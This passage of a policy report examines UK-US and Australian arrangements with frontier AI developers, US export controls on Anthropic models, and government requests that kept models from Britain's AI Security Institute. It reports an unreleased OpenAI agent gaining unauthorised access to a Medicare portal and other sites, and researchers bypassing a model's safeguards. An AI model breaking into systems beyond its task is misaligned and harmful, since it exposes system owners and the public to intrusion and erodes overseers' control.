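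The governments also intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* quotes lawyers who thought the deal could shape how British law develops. Parliament could still pass a frontier AI law, but American officials could then complain that Britain had gone back on its word.

The two governments will only explore "opportunities for collaboration" on secure infrastructure. This could be useful if it led to a shared standard for protecting model weights from theft, but the governments named no standard, deadline or responsible body.

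Under the provision closest to safety testing, AISI is to work with its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), towards best practice in standards and metrology, the science of measurement. The two institutes are also to improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and to exchange staff.

The method of measurement affects what a test result means. Suppose AISI gives a model ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack and CAISI gives the same model two. The American result will probably look more reassuring. If the institutes agreed on a method, each could rely on the other's results, and a developer could support one round of tests instead of two. A common method would also help companies sell in both countries. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), suspected that the joint work on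 standards was also meant to set the international agenda and outpace China.

The word "safety" appears once in the memorandum, in reference to nuclear power. The UK and US AI institutes had both dropped the word from their names earlier in 2025. *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), a White House summary, says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership.

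The provision gives neither institute a right to access a model. The US could have promised not to obstruct AISI's access to American developers' models. That promise would have been useful in September 2026, when the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI. The US later reversed that request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

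The US signed similar technology deals with Japan on 28 October 2025 and South Korea a day later. Both promote AI exports and provide for cooperation between CAISI and the partner's AI safety institute, so Britain doesn't seem to have gained much from having the largest and most experienced testing team. Japan had agreed in its trade negotiations to invest $550 billion in the US, and South Korea $350 billion, whereas American companies were promising to invest in Britain. Yet all three countries got roughly the same testing clause, which suggests that the US was working from a template and that nobody gave up much for the clause or gained much from it.

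### Legal force

The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. Narayan called it "a political and policy-level understanding" in a January 2026 answer (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). Either government can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless the two governments agree on another date.

Under a less noticed sentence that turned out to matter more, the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement the two countries had reached in May 2025. That agreement covered tariffs on cars, steel and beef, among other things. The governments had therefore made their AI testing institutes' work under the memorandum conditional on progress in talks about farm goods and metals. They didn't define "substantive progress" or say who would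 judge it.

### Who pledged the £31 billion

The memorandum contains no investment figures. The £31 billion that ministers announced alongside it came from companies, and the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* gives enough detail to break down that total.

| Company | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion over four years | Cloud and AI data centres, running costs, and a supercomputer built with Nscale |
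| Google | £5 billion over two years | A data centre in Hertfordshire, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind's work |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | AI data centres, including one in Scotland |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion by 2030 | Its UK business and new research teams |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres |
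| Scale AI | £39 million over two years | A larger European headquarters in London |

These add up to about £31.4 billion. The government credited "American tech firms" with more than £31 billion, but the total falls to £30.4 billion without AI Pathfinder, which is British.

Microsoft pledged 70% of the money. Its pledge includes "ongoing operations", so some of it would pay for running a business that already employed 6,000 people in Britain. Google's figure includes research and engineering. Its Hertfordshire data centre was opening that week, so Google must have decided to build it long before. The most specific part of Microsoft's pledge was the supercomputer at Loughton, but Microsoft left its deal with Nscale for that supercomputer in October 2026.

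Frontier developers contributed little of the investment. Google is the only company in the table that both trains leading models and put a figure on its investment. OpenAI appears in the government's announcement through Stargate UK, but without an investment figure.

The government attached no published safety term to any of these pledges. In the announcement, the two governments promise to work more closely on "the science of AI security", but no company undertook to give AISI a model earlier, meet a security standard or hold back a dangerous release. Most of the companies couldn't have promised early access or a delayed release. CoreWeave rents out computing power and BlackRock manages investments, so neither decides when a frontier model is released. Ministers could, for example, have asked the data centre companies to protect model weights stored in their buildings from theft.

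### The £24.25 billion claim

Two months later, on 20 November 2025, the UK government said in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* that companies had committed £24.25 billion "in this last month alone". It didn't publish a list of commitments that adds up to this total.

The largest item in the announcement is an £18 billion, five-year programme by AI Pathfinder. The company was starting with £150 million of chips in Northamptonshire, although in September the government had put its initial investment there at more than £1 billion. The next largest is £10 billion for an AI Growth Zone in South Wales, but a note at the end says work was "underway to secure an investor" for the site. The data centre company Equinix had recently committed £4 billion to a site in Hertfordshire. Groq, Perplexity and Zoom were together adding about £200 million.

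No combination of these sums makes £24.25 billion. Without the £18 billion programme, they come to about £14.4 billion, even counting all the Welsh money. The government must therefore have included some of AI Pathfinder's distant plans, or investments it didn't name. Either way, the whole total isn't "committed" as a bank or builder would use the word.

Ministers described AI investment more cautiously once MPs asked about contracts. On 13 November 2025 they told Parliament that they had "secured" over £70 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in a year (UK Parliament's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025)). The following March an MP asked what proportion of the private AI investment announced since 2024 was contractually committed. In his answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan gave no proportion and said firms had "pledged" a total of £100 billion. He added that investment decisions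 were a matter for private companies, and repeated this in April when an MP asked about OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK (Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026)).

That fairly describes how business works, but it weakens the case for treating the pledges as Britain's reward for light regulation or close relations with Washington, because a company that can cancel without penalty has given the government little more than an announcement.

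### The suspension

The United States paused implementing the deal within three months. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) reports that British officials confirmed the pause on 16 December 2025. It also cites a New York Times report that American officials were frustrated by three British policies: the digital services tax, a 2% charge on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces; online safety rules, which oblige platforms to deal with illegal content; and restrictions on food imports.

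None of these issues was new. In its *Fact Sheet*, the Office of the US Trade Representative had demanded the tax's removal when the trade agreement was reached in May. In November the two sides discussed "tariffs and non-tariff barriers, digital and services", according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Trade* (2025). The chancellor then kept the tax in that month's Budget. It raises about £800 million a year, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*.

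Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, gave the official reason on X. He cited the clause that ties the memorandum to the trade agreement and hoped to resume work "once the UK has made substantial progress in implementing its commitments" (ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*). This differed subtly from the signed text, which refers to progress in general, not specifically to Britain's. Because the memorandum doesn't say who judges progress, Kratsios could apply his own reading. He also didn't have to give the notice required for leaving the deal.

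British officials took it as a tactic. One told City AM that it was "hardball negotiating" and that Britain would stand its ground. Ministers insisted they would not bargain away digital rules or taxes.

### What linking AI to trade achieved

Negotiating several subjects together can help a smaller country. Britain might care more about AI cooperation than beef quotas, while the US might care more about beef quotas, so each could give up what it values less. British ministers could also point to gains from the wider trade agreement, including an American tariff on cars cut to 10%.

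The UK is at a disadvantage because the US has more to withhold on almost every subject. Once AI cooperation was part of the trade talks, American negotiators could suspend it over a tax on search engines, and British ministers had nothing to withhold in the AI part of the deal that the US would miss as much. A dispute about online safety rules could then interrupt the two institutes' work on measuring dangerous capabilities, even though that work benefits both countries and is unrelated to the trade disputes.

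In this case the threat was fairly weak. The memorandum came with no money, and pausing it cost Britain much less than £800 million a year, so the government kept the tax. The prospect of tariffs seems to have worked better. In August 2026 the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100% tariffs was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax, according to Ventura's *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). The change of prime minister in July complicates this explanation. But PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that days before Burnham took office, British diplomats tried to reassure American officials that he wouldn't target US technology firms, so the new government was already anxious about Washington's reaction.

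There is no public sign that the suspension stopped AISI and CAISI from working together. The two countries had signed a separate agreement on testing in April 2024, and the 2025 memorandum expressly leaves existing agreements unchanged. Defence cooperation on AI also continued separately, and in September 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence and the US Department of Defense announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems that includes work to protect critical infrastructure (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)). Britain would probably do better to keep testing in agreements like these, run by technical or security officials, than to put it in one that trade negotiators could suspend.

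### The deal in December 2026

The deal remains in place, but work on it has only partly resumed. Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in February 2026 that ministers were having regular discussions about resuming work (Parallel Parliament), and the Financial Times reported the same month that talks had restarted. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the two sides still hadn't settled their differences over the digital services tax and online safety by late October. The UK government had said it was willing to discuss the tax, but Politico reported that it wanted to replace the tax with an international arrangement rather than simply scrap it. Neither government appears to have announced a full resumption since.

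Ministers have nonetheless described the deal as a success. On 5 June 2026 Kyle, by then business secretary, told a conference in Brussels that it had led to £300 billion of commercial activity, and proposed a similar deal with the EU (Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). This figure is nearly ten times the investment announced in September 2025 and roughly equals a year's trade between Britain and the US, so the memorandum can't plausibly have caused all of that activity.

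On the same day, the government answered an MP who had asked about progress on setting up the ministerial working group meant to oversee the deal. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentions continuing ministerial discussions with the US but no group or members. Ministers hadn't technically missed a deadline, because the memorandum gives them six months from the date it becomes operative, and the two governments have never publicly fixed that date. The memorandum's yearly progress reviews run from the same date.

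## How Washington decides what allies may test and use

In mid-April 2026 Anthropic's head for the UK and northern Europe said that British financial institutions would get Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Six weeks later British banks still didn't have it, though they wanted to use it. MEXC's *Bailey says UK banks still cannot access Mythos, blames US political hold-up* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis and blamed American politics for the delay. In June the US government went further and issued a legal order.

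### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model, even inside the US. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the letter's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

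Export controls usually work through published rules on which goods need a licence for which destinations. The Commerce Department can instead use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed the Anthropic letter had no interagency review. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off America's allies without the State Department's agreement.

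Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the powers Lutnick cited concerns the risk of exports reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used that power to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. It had also advised companies since 2009 that using cloud software remotely doesn't count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process required by law.

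These objections couldn't help Anthropic on the day. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that government agencies, banks and large firms in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand lost access without warning, as did AISI. The outlet later ran an article rejecting the hacking claim in that headline, but the first article's account of who lost access is consistent with a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. AISI still received no exemption.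 The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, which allied governments reportedly kept.

### What Washington got for lifting it

The government acted after Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The public evidence for a worldwide ban seems weak.

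On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. So a British engineer at an American power company could apparently use Mythos 5 before Britain's cyber defenders could.

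Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 access to Glasswing's other members, at home and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply them, but it may have been waiting because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls if it broke its commitments.

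Those commitments are more specific than anything in Britain's memoranda. Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release, staff to work alongside the testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Some of this continued earlier work with American testers, and Anthropic had its own reasons to offer it. Still, the US got a definite change to a product within 18 days, which no British memorandum is known to have achieved. Getting it involved a shutdown that also took a defensive tool away from American and allied companies.

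### Control by request

The US government meanwhile got similar results from OpenAI without an order. In late June two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

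In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating who could use the most advanced models. Two unnamed people told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners in their restricted programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). An unnamed White House official denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (quoted in Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*).

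The official had a point about the law. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the companies' behaviour fits CNBC's account better. Anthropic was openly coordinating its list of partners with the government, and OpenAI had shared its own list. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the scheme. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product for 18 days will probably treat a request from Washington almost as an instruction.

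### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. This seems to be the first time Anthropic has kept a major model from the institute before release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called it the first time any developer had done so, but Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in 2025.

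The British government played the matter down. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week. On that evidence, withholding Mythos 5.1 could have been Anthropic's own decision and limited to that model.

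On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. AISI kept working with the models it had, including GPT-6 Astra.

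A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when AISI tested Fable 5 before launch, in the same weeks as the US government. The policy may have been newer than the official suggested, or officials may have applied it unevenly.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The 17 days usually given for the interruption are the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, not necessarily how long the interruption lasted. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by then. If open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks in four to seven months, a 40-day wait could use up between a fifth and a third of the time British organisations have to prepare.

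### Why promises to allies give way

A request alone was enough to break AISI's arrangements with developers. Whether a stronger agreement would have held depends on what Washington is prepared to do.

| | Washington makes a request | Washington issues a legal order |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding promise to an ally | The company can agree without breaching a contract | The company must obey |
| Binding contract with an ally | Agreeing would breach the contract, so the company has a reason to refuse | The company must obey, and the contract determines who bears the cost |

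A company loses very little by breaking a non-binding promise to an ally, but it might lose a great deal by disappointing its home government, so even a small risk of retaliation is enough to make it side with its home government. The US also has memoranda with the developers, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated theirs by May. Washington can rely on its memoranda more safely than London can rely on its own, because Washington can issue an order if a developer refuses a request.

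A binding contract would help most when Washington asks a developer to withhold a model but does not order it to. Suppose Anthropic had agreed by contract to give AISI each new model four weeks before launch. Anthropic could then have told the White House that withholding Mythos 5.1 would breach the contract. Officials would have had to either let the test go ahead or issue an order, which they might have had to defend in court and before Congress.

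This protection would be modest unless the penalty were large. If losing its best models cut Anthropic's revenue by 5%, an 18-day shutdown would cost it about $170 million at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026. If the contract set damages of £5 million (about $6.5 million) for a missed test, Anthropic would do better to pay them whenever it thought that refusing the White House carried more than a 4% chance of another shutdown. Damages that small would mostly give the company an excuse to resist if it already wanted to.

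No contract can make a company supply a model in defiance of a legal order, but a buyer can prepare for the loss. Spencer Fane notes that 18 days without a model falls between a short outage, for which suppliers usually give a credit, and a long one that might let the customer terminate. It recommends terms written for this case, including prompt notice, lower fees, help with moving to another model and eventually a right to leave. A ministry could also arrange a tested substitute from another supplier, though if both suppliers are American, one new policy in Washington could cut off both models.

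A British testing law would have the same limit. It would give a company a good reason to refuse an informal request, but would not let it disobey an American order. Running a model on British servers would not have been enough by itself in June either, because the order covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

### Who should test first

The American case for getting access first is strongest for models like Mythos. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can find them in American government systems, and officials want to fix those flaws before more people can exploit them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives this as the White House's aim. Each extra organisation with early access is also another place where a spy could steal the model or an employee could misuse it. The US government has legal authority over the developers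 and would face much of the blame if one of their models caused a disaster.

This justifies a short head start better than it justifies keeping AISI out until American agencies are ready. AISI is a small, specialist government body that already handles dangerous models, so giving it access adds far less risk than a public launch. Once a company puts a model on general sale, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, foreign hackers can use it whether or not AISI has tested it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he is right about capacity, the US may learn less about its own companies' models when AISI can't test them.

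If American agencies test a model first, the US can easily become the only government to test it before release. If those agencies use all 30 days that the June scheme allows, AISI gets no time before release unless the developer postpones its launch, which developers have strong commercial reasons not to do. The two institutes could avoid this problem by testing at the same time.

Allies object to the secrecy as well as the delay. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine models, but objects that the US takes a "preview before the preview" under a classified threshold, so outsiders can't see which models qualify or why. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models are set out in published law. An ally that can't see the criteria can't plan for an interruption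 or show that it has met the conditions for avoiding one.

RUSI also warns that cutting allies off will encourage them to build their own models or use open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said after the June order that "every nation will be asking what they need to achieve sovereignty". Companies including BAE Systems announced that they would design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Such a model would be hard to fund, but open-weight models are already available, and Washington can't switch off downloaded copies. The US pre-release review agreed in August covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so American policy may make open models more attractive to foreign buyers.

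### Why Washington reversed

Very little is public about why the administration changed its mind. The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). That is plausible, but it is also the explanation most flattering to the British government, and the newspaper's account doesn't establish what Narayan offered or argued. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, describes a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents. American agencies may also have finished testing the September models, in which case they no longer needed the request.

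The Telegraph's report of restored access covers Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. If Google DeepMind had also been withholding models, Washington overrode even the company's written promise of "priority technical access".

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The reversal weakens his prediction for now, but neither government appears to have published any terms for it. Britain would be better protected if the US committed in writing to finish its agencies' review within, say, two weeks, and to let developers give the model to AISI after that. Even if the commitment weren't binding, a developer could cite it when the next request came.

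## What Australia, Canada and other allies obtained

Australia signed its first memorandum with a frontier developer on 1 April 2026, when Amodei met the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in Canberra. Like Britain's memoranda, it has no legal effect. But Australian officials have since released some of the papers behind it, so outsiders can see more of what the government wanted.

### The Anthropic memorandum, clause by clause

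The table is based on the text published by the Australian Government (2026). It lists each clause as "firm" or "soft", using the same scale as for the British memoranda.

| Clause | What the parties agreed | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Laws | Anthropic is "committed to upholding Australia's laws and values" | Firm, but it had to obey the law anyway |
| 2.1 Safety | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute | Soft |
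| 2.2 Research | Anthropic "will also explore" a larger presence in Australia and safety research with universities | Soft |
| 3.1 Economic data | Using Anthropic's Economic Index, its data on how people use Claude, to study AI's effects on the economy | Soft |
| 3.2 Energy | Anthropic "welcomes opportunities to engage" on planning | Soft |
| 3.3 Data centres | Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations | Firm |
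| 4.1 Supply chains | Forecasting what infrastructure frontier AI will need | Soft |
| 5.1 Startups and skills | Support for startups, research and training | Soft |
| 5.2 Local benefits | Anthropic "intends to take steps" towards giving local firms and researchers access to its infrastructure | Soft |
| 5.3 Public service | "Explore opportunities" for government use of AI | Soft |

Clause 2.1, the main safety term, has no verb, but read with the introduction it means that the parties "intend to cooperate" through technical exchanges. Anthropic does not commit to giving the Australian institute a model, taking part in a test or reporting an incident. Clause 4.1 is headed "Promoting supply chain security", but it concerns planning for data centres, not protecting model weights from theft. Only clause 5.3 addresses how Claude should behave. It lists "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic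 values" as part of the possible work with the public service, but neither party defined those values.

Anthropic offered much better terms on its own website than the ones the minister signed. It wrote that it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks, and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". An Australian official could fairly quote these terms back to the company, but Anthropic wrote them alone and can decide what they mean. It also made a firmer promise there to share economic data, beginning with mining, farming, health care and finance. This data should help the treasury more than the safety institute.

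As in Britain, signing brings no advantage in public purchasing. The Australian text also rules out any advantage in grants and "regulatory decisions", so Anthropic can't claim that the government promised it lighter rules in return.

### What Australian officials asked for

*Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' briefing for ministers, puts investment first. It lists three aims for the meeting: to encourage Anthropic's investment, to mark the signing, and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Officials advised ministers to mention Australia's renewable energy, land and talent. Safety was among the areas where the government hoped to "turn intent into action". Officials blacked out parts of the papers before releasing them, so they may have asked for more than the public can see.

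Australian officials did ask for the one firm new term, clause 3.3. On 11 March Simon Writer, a senior official, told Anthropic he wanted to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the government's expectations of data centre developers, which set out how such investment should serve the national interest. Anthropic signed the memorandum with the clause in it three weeks later. The request was probably easy to accept, because the department had consulted Anthropic while writing the expectations. Anthropic had also promised in the US to pay its share of the cost of new power generation and transmission, and it extended that promise to Australia.

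Officials described the memorandum as a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate details, including on safety. Papers released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that Writer circulated a confidentiality deed with the draft memorandum on 13 March. A deed normally binds whoever signs it, and this one could have made Anthropic more willing to tell officials about unreleased models. It isn't publicly known whether the parties signed it.

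Officials also drew up an agenda for a one-hour technical meeting with Anthropic on safety. One fifteen-minute item included "reporting protocols for potential crisis impacting public safety", but the memorandum contains no such protocol.

Most of the investment was still only hoped for. Anthropic had announced a Sydney office three weeks before the signing. On the day of the signing, it gave four research institutions A$3 million in credits for using Claude and said it was exploring investments in data centres. According to the briefing, the US was the only country where Anthropic was building its own data centres.

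### The Medicare breach

Eleven weeks after the signing, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI hacked into an Australian government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

OpenAI was evaluating an internal agent that lacked its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. On 19 June in Australia (18 June in the US), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got the server to run its commands without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

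OpenAI didn't notice the breach for almost two months. It discovered it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a search it began after its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, provides for tip-offs from the public.

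The government then added to the delay. Services Australia's staff first saw the email in a daily inbox check almost 36 hours after it arrived, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A duty to report incidents would have helped only if the government had also named an office to receive the reports and staffed it properly.

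Nothing Australia had negotiated was much use here. OpenAI's programme for the country covered infrastructure, skills and local businesses (OpenAI, 2025), and its infrastructure memorandum was with NEXTDC, a data centre company (Pollock, 2025, *OpenAI announces raft of partnerships with Australian companies*). The Anthropic memorandum contains no duty to notify, so it would not have helped even if the agent had been Anthropic's.

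The direct harm was small. Albanese called the effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Voters were already suspicious of AI. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes an August poll in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. A breach of Medicare, which Australians prize, gave them a concrete reason to be suspicious.

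### What OpenAI promised Australia

OpenAI at first seemed reluctant to appear in public. Both OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing planned for 1 October, citing short notice, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. But OpenAI had already apologised in writing, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it undertook to work with the country on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to incidents like the Medicare portal breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company also committed money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force.

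On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, and keep them updated. He also said it would check tests of its agents going back to November 2025 and monitor new models more closely during training. White adds that OpenAI was introducing an "immediate intervention" system for agents capable of unauthorised actions.

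Kwon also disclosed useful facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state websites, and that the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have found the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. The share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to alignment (making AI systems do what their users intend) had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". That much computing power would cost an enormous amount of money, but nobody outside the company can check what it counts as alignment work.

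Much of this would have happened without Australia. OpenAI began the review because of Hugging Face, and was spending more than $500,000 a day on it, a rate equal to about half a percent of its expected revenue for 2026. Australia had more influence on the promise of immediate notification, because the government and the committee had criticised the delay in notification. Every other country whose systems an OpenAI agent might enter also benefits from the promise, without having had to negotiate for it.

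### What Australia proposes to make law

The government soon wanted more than promises. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported on 25 September that it was considering mandatory reporting of security breaches. On 10 November Albanese announced a law, planned for 2027, covering all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to do three things:

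- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

A new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that failed to comply. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

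The words "every stage of development" matter because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing. A law limited to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it. But Australian inspectors would find it hard to check a training run in California, and would depend on the company's own logs or on evaluators it had let in. If a developer refused to cooperate, the regulator could fine only its Australian business.

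The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach, though some commit it to less than that suggests. One only asks agencies to "consider options" for reforming the criminal law, including penalties for the worst regulatory breaches. Another option is an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply if a company's model caused harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would fill a gap, because hacking laws usually require somebody to have intended the intrusion, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The government has withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

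The government probably had reasons for the law besides the breach. Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI oversight earlier in 2026, and Information Age says the breach gave the government "more fuel" for legislation. Carly Kind, the privacy commissioner, has argued that companies calling for new regulation may not realise how far existing law covers them, particularly on cybersecurity. Even AISI would struggle to test every new model, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test them.

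OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. This suggests that reporting incidents is a small burden for them, or at least a smaller one than opposing it would have been that week. The duty to allow independent evaluation will be a better test of Australia's bargaining power, particularly if the government wants it to happen before release.

### Canada and Cohere

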